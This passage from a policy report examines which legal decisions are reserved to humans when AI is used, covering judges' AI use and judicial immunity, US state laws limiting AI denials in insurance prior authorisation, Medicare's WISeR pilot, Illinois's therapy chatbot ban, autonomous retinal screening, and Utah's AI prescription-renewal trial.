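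Few judges reported using AI in ways that a reserved-decision rule would forbid. Of the 110 who answered this question, five used AI to "inform decisions" and two used it to "make decisions". Those two judges were not asked what they meant, so they might have let a chatbot choose the winner of a case or asked one whether to grant a lawyer another week. Research is also hard to separate from decision-making, because a tool that picks which five precedents a judge reads can affect the result without recommending one.

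The figures are rough because more than three-quarters of the sample did not reply, and judges who rely heavily on AI may have been reluctant to admit it. Fifteen judges who had reported using a tool later selected "I don't use AI in my work". Judges may also not know how their staff use AI. About a fifth formally banned AI in their chambers, and almost a quarter had no official policy. One judge used no AI tools but received research from a spouse who did.

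In 2025 the federal courts' administrative office issued nonbinding guidance that cautions judges against delegating core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. Keckley (2026) reports in *Illinois Forms Committee To Develop AI Standards* that the Illinois Supreme Court set up a committee in December 2026 to write ethics standards for AI in the state's courts.

### Suing, appealing and finding out

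A litigant who believes a machine decided the case will probably not be able to sue the judge. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued a Nevada family judge, Mari Parlade, for allegedly relying "wholly" on AI. He argued that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act, so the immunity that protects judges from lawsuits should not apply. A federal court dismissed the claim on 12 August 2026 (Berman 2026, *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge’s Decision Was “Wholly” Made*). Parlade was immune because issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute was about a case before her, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside her chambers. This immunity covers even mistaken or malicious rulings.

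The court did not find that Parlade had used AI, and Berman notes that nothing in the decision supports the allegation. Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued* points out that the court also did not decide whether judges may lawfully use AI.

The court based immunity on the type of act, not on who or what did the thinking. This fits awkwardly with the idea that only a human can judge, since on that view a ruling by software might not be a judicial act at all. But making immunity depend on who did the thinking would be worse, because any losing party could sue the judge by alleging that the ruling read as if a chatbot had written it. Immunity blocks only lawsuits against the judge, not appeals or disciplinary complaints.

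Appeals have succeeded when the AI made an obvious mistake. In September 2026 India's Supreme Court cancelled a customs penalty of 4.25 billion rupees on a diamond trader, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). The official who imposed it had relied on precedents that did not exist or he had misdescribed, apparently because an AI had supplied them. In another Indian case, the Supreme Court called a trial court's reliance on invented precedents "misconduct", not merely an error, according to Mondaq.

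Both cases were discovered because someone looked up a precedent and could not find it. As models invent fewer precedents, a judge who adopts a ruling written by a model without thinking will leave less evidence. If the ruling is also correct, the losing party's only ground of appeal may be that no human made it, which they may be unable to prove.

India's draft is meant to deal with this through disclosure. Courts would have to tell the parties when AI materially assisted with their case, keep a register of approved systems and audit each one at least once a year. Judges could not excuse a bad decision by blaming fabricated AI output or an opaque system. A party harmed by a prohibited use could complain, but the complaint would go to the same court that had used the AI. That court could make whatever order it thought fit, and the draft leaves open whether the original judgment would stand.

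## Which medical decisions are reserved to clinicians

Italy's AI law leaves medical decisions to doctors just as it leaves rulings to judges. American law is more piecemeal. In a growing number of states, an insurer's software may approve a treatment but may not refuse it, and in Illinois software may not act as a therapist. Yet since 2018 American clinics have been able to screen people with diabetes for eye disease without a doctor looking at the images, and Utah might eventually let Doctronic's chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval.

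### How an insurer reviews a request

Suppose Helen's doctor prescribes prefilled insulin syringes because of her poor eyesight. Her insurer requires prior authorisation, which means it must agree to pay before she gets them. The doctor's office sends a request with part of her medical record, and the insurer's software compares it with the plan's criteria. If the request meets them, the software can approve it in seconds. Otherwise a nurse usually reviews it, and a doctor who works for the insurer may make the final decision. Helen can appeal to the insurer and then to an outside reviewer.

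An adverse determination is a decision to deny, reduce or delay coverage on medical grounds. Insurers can make one before, during or after treatment. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) cites a survey of 93 insurers in 16 states that found 84% used AI or machine learning for some part of their work.

Many laws let software approve coverage requests but not deny them, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial saves it money and leaves a patient without care. An approval also follows the judgment of a clinician who has seen the patient, whereas a denial by software would overrule that judgment without another clinician considering the case.

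Following the rule also takes fairly little clinician time. Private Medicare plans approve about 92% of requests, according to Mondaq. Clinicians who spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 requests would need 250 hours. If software could approve 920 of them by itself, clinicians would need only 20 hours for the other 80.

A clinician can sign a decision without considering the case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the reviews took place after treatment and did not deny anyone care. A law that required only a doctor's signature would have allowed these rejections.

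### Five state laws on denials

California's SB 1120, which became a model for other states, bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may decide that care is unnecessary. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four newer laws, two of which have not yet taken effect.

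| State | In force | Who must take part in a denial | What the law requires of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2025 | A licensed physician or other competent professional | Consider the treating provider's advice and the patient's history and circumstances |
| Washington | June 2026 | A licensed physician or other health professional | Consider the same three things, and do not rely solely on AI |
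| Iowa | July 2026 | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer | Give written reasons, and do not use AI as the sole basis |
| Georgia | January 2027 | A qualified person, with a clinical peer participating | Do not let AI supersede the peer's judgment |
| Utah | January 2027 | The individual who makes the decision | Exercise independent medical judgment, and do not rely solely on any other source |

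Suppose the software recommends denying Helen's syringes because ordinary ones are cheaper. Iowa's law, like Europe's rule on "solely" automated decisions, would let a reviewer simply agree and sign a letter giving the software's reasons. Georgia's law protects the judgement of a clinical peer, meaning a clinician with comparable training, but a peer can "participate" in a review without forming much of a view.

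California and Washington tell the reviewer what to look at. A reviewer who follows those instructions should find the key fact, the note about Helen's eyesight, but could still defer to the software after reading it. Of the five laws, only Utah's expressly requires independent judgement, in wording much like that of a 2025 Arizona law. A bill pending in Oklahoma would require a human reviewer but, as Mondaq points out, would not stop that person from simply relying on the AI.

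Even Utah's wording is hard to enforce. If reviewers accept 99% of recommended denials, the software may be excellent or the reviewers may not be checking. Washington will make insurers report the percentage of denials that AI aided, but regulators can't tell from that number which explanation is right. They could learn more by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers caught.

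These laws also protect fewer people than they seem to. DHInsights reports that only nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. Most workers with insurance from an employer are in plans where the employer pays the medical bills itself, and federal law exempts these plans from most state insurance rules. The federal government requires a "full and fair" review of these workers' claims, but KFF notes that it has not explained what this means for AI. The Trump administration has also asked Congress to override many state AI laws, which could include these.

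### Medicare's WISeR programme

Private insurers that run plans under Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, may use AI to help with a decision. According to Holland & Knight's *Regulation of AI in Healthcare Utilization Management and Prior Authorization Increases* (2024), they may not rely on it alone to decide whether care is necessary and must consider the individual patient's condition.

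Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, seldom required prior authorisation until January 2026. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model then introduced it for 13 kinds of service in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Six technology companies, one per state, use AI to help review the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to make every recommendation not to pay. If a provider does not request authorisation in advance, the claim is reviewed after treatment and before payment.

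The government had good reason to look more closely at some of these services. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites KFF figures on skin substitutes, which doctors use to cover wounds. Average spending per service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, when total spending was $10.3 billion. Changes in patients' wounds are unlikely to explain this increase.

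But the companies keep a share of the money that Medicare saves on denied claims. Mondaq's article puts it at up to 20%, while the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts it at up to 25%. At 20%, denying one skin substitute at the average price could earn a company $4,240. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". Requiring a clinician to make the denial does not remove this incentive if the clinician works for the company.

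Patients and doctors have complained mostly about delay. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who gets regular spinal injections for back pain. This year he drove to Oklahoma City, learned that he needed approval, and had to return about a month later. The two trips took ten hours on the road. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form, and he did not go.

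The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued CMS for its records of the programme. The group's article *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials, as well as reports of patient harm. In the first three months, CMS asked at least four of the six companies for information or a plan to correct problems, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the programme. CMS plans to extend it to more services and to exempt providers with a good record.

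Neprash and Michael Barnett compared the six states with the rest of the country before and after the programme began. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal injections like Curry's fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%. Services outside the programme did not change significantly, according to TechTarget, so the new requirement probably caused the fall. Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

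The comparison also cannot separate the effect of AI from that of prior authorisation, since requiring requests that only people reviewed might have reduced treatment just as much. Some of the fall may have come from patients and doctors who never sent a request. A rule about who may deny care does not help a patient who gives up because of an extra five-hour round trip, since nobody denied the treatment.

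### Therapy in Illinois and Utah

Since August 2025, only licensed professionals, not AI, may provide therapy in Illinois. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, and may have it draft treatment plans if they review and approve them. The AI may not conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect clients' emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada passed a similar restriction the same year.

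One argument for these laws is that a chatbot's bad answer can be dangerous. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots with a message from someone who had just lost a job and asked which bridges in New York were over 25 metres high. Some chatbots listed bridges and missed the possible suicide risk. Newer models may do better, but a therapist can also notice when a client stops turning up and call for help, and can lose their licence for neglecting a client. Some argue that part of the value of a medical consultation is that another person takes responsibility for the patient. If the same is true of therapy, better answers from chatbots would not fully replace it.

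The case against reserving therapy to clinicians is that many people who cannot find or afford a therapist will get no therapy. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. Among users with depression, depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51%, significantly more than in the control group. However, the control group was on a waiting list, so the trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, and staff monitored the chatbot's messages for safety.

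Illinois law would apparently prohibit a company from offering a chatbot like Therabot as therapy, even if the evidence for it improved. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, and it is unclear how far it applies to general chatbots, which people already ask for emotional support. The law could therefore block a chatbot that researchers have tested for this purpose while people keep using others that have not been tested for it.

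Utah instead regulates mental health chatbots. A 2025 law requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies may do with users' personal information. The state has also let the company Legion Health test a chatbot that renews some psychiatric prescriptions. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that the chatbot's decisions must match those of clinicians in more than 98% of the first 250 cases before it can renew any prescription without prior review.

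### A camera that diagnoses without a doctor

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI, IDx-DR, in 2018. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. The FDA has since authorised similar products from other companies.

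In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 people with diabetes. It detected 87.2% of those with more than mild diabetic retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild retinopathy, it would therefore find about 87 of them, miss about 13 and send about 84 of the other 900 to a specialist unnecessarily.

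Thirteen missed cases would be hard to defend if every patient would otherwise have seen a specialist, but many would not, and a less accurate test can find more disease if far more people take it. In the ACCESS trial, Wolf and colleagues (2024) offered young people with diabetes either the AI test at their usual clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, all of the first group had completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of the second.

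This decision suits automation in other ways too. The question of whether the retina is damaged has a right answer, so answering it involves weak discretion in Dworkin's sense. Specialists could therefore check the software's answers against the right ones before any clinic used it. The software does not choose a treatment, and the company that makes it has accepted liability for its errors.

### Utah's prescription chatbot

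Utah law lets only licensed people prescribe. To allow Doctronic's chatbot to renew prescriptions, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division agreed in October 2025 not to enforce certain rules against the company for a year. The division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the chatbot's renewals, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but they can infer less than usual from a doctor's name on the prescription about who has taken professional responsibility for it.

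*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the trial initially covered 190 common drugs and cost $4 per renewal. It excluded drugs for attention deficit disorder and injectable drugs, so Helen could not use it for her insulin. The agreement also rules out all controlled substances, such as opioids. Patients photograph their pill bottle, and if the national database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a doctor. In the final phase, doctors would review only 5–10% of renewals each month.

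TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from the first five months, when doctors checked every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed in 91% of those. The AI referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered the referral necessary in 69% of them. For every 1,000 requests, doctors therefore disagreed with about 65 of the AI's 720 renewal recommendations and did not consider about 87 of its 280 referrals necessary.

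| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Pass to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Thought the AI too cautious | 87 |

Without a prior check, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have led to a renewal for which a doctor wanted more information, such as a recent blood test. Not all of these renewals would have caused harm. In an early status report, the state's AI office said the disagreements carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. But the doctors judged the requests from what the chatbot had collected, so they might have missed the same facts it did. Automation bias may also have made them more likely to agree with the chatbot.

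The 91% figure would not meet the standards for Utah's newer trials, if they measure agreement in the same way. Legion needs more than 98% agreement, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a 95% threshold for trials like Nolla's acne app. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI about as often as with each other. If so, a 98% threshold might require a chatbot to agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other.

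After about three months, the office had received no reports of serious harm, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If a drug seriously harms none of 250 patients, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases. Outside testers who attacked the system found weaknesses. The office did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited.

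### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the trial from the news. Eleven of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the trial, arguing that renewals require a clinician to reassess the patient. Alan Smith, the family physician who heads the board, told the Associated Press that officials had in effect told members "you don't have a say in it."

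The state refused to suspend the trial. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, dated 21 April 2026, officials replied that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. Their reply answered the worry about immediate danger but not the objection to the trial's eventual aim, which was to remove that approval.

The board has gained some influence since then. It now has a working group that discusses proposals with the AI office. Doctronic originally needed 250 reviewed prescriptions in total before moving to the second phase, but now needs 250 in each group of drugs and the office's approval. The state also removed two drugs from the list: butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Nolla met the board before its trial began, and a physician the board chose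 will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.

Doctronic's first year was due to end in October 2026, and the office says it will decide whether to continue the programme rather than renew it automatically. HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the programme. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more trials that the state had meanwhile approved: Nolla's acne app, another refill service and an app that plans pelvic floor exercises. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene over Doctronic, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So a company that renews heart medicines could gather much of its evidence on patients, with doctors checking, whereas a company that wanted to photograph retinas had to show the FDA its accuracy first.

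### Why some decisions stay with clinicians

Utah's AI office says it is less willing to test a use of AI when a mistake would do more harm and be harder to undo. Reversibility explains why the state started with refills and acne creams, and part of why Illinois worries about suicidal clients. It does not explain the insurance laws, because Helen can appeal a denial and may get her syringes a month later, while a patient cannot undo an unnecessary operation that software approved.

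The insurance laws make more sense as protection against losing care, because only a denial takes away something a doctor has recommended. Doctronic's system has a similar asymmetry, since the AI can approve a renewal but passes doubtful cases to a doctor. But automatic approval is less safe for renewals, because an insurer's software approves what a doctor has just requested, while the chatbot may renew a drug that a doctor chose many months ago and would now stop. With the retinal camera, a negative result is the riskier one, because a patient whose disease the camera misses may go untreated for a year.

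Conflicts of interest are a stronger reason to restrict insurers and WISeR's contractors, which can profit from denying care. Doctronic charges for renewals, so it may have a financial interest in approving them. The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by sending fewer cases to a doctor. Regulators should check that this is true in practice, because a rule that only prevents wrongful refusals would not cover a company that approved too much.

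Clinicians have an interest in keeping the work that these laws reserve to them. Social workers' representatives supported the Illinois law, and the California Medical Association sponsored SB 1120. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* quotes Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, as saying that most practitioners regard the division of work in medicine as "kind of sacred". Utah had already changed part of that division by letting pharmacists and nurse practitioners prescribe. Doctors' interest in keeping the work is a reason to test their warnings about side effects rather than accept them on authority, though it does not make the warnings wrong.

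Most of the new insurance laws restrict only insurers' software, although hospitals and clinics also use AI to write up visits and choose billing codes, sometimes ones that pay more. Indiana's 2026 law restricts both insurers and providers. An insurer may not use AI alone to reduce a payment on grounds of medical necessity until a person has read the patient's record, and a provider may not use AI to submit a claim that no person has reviewed.
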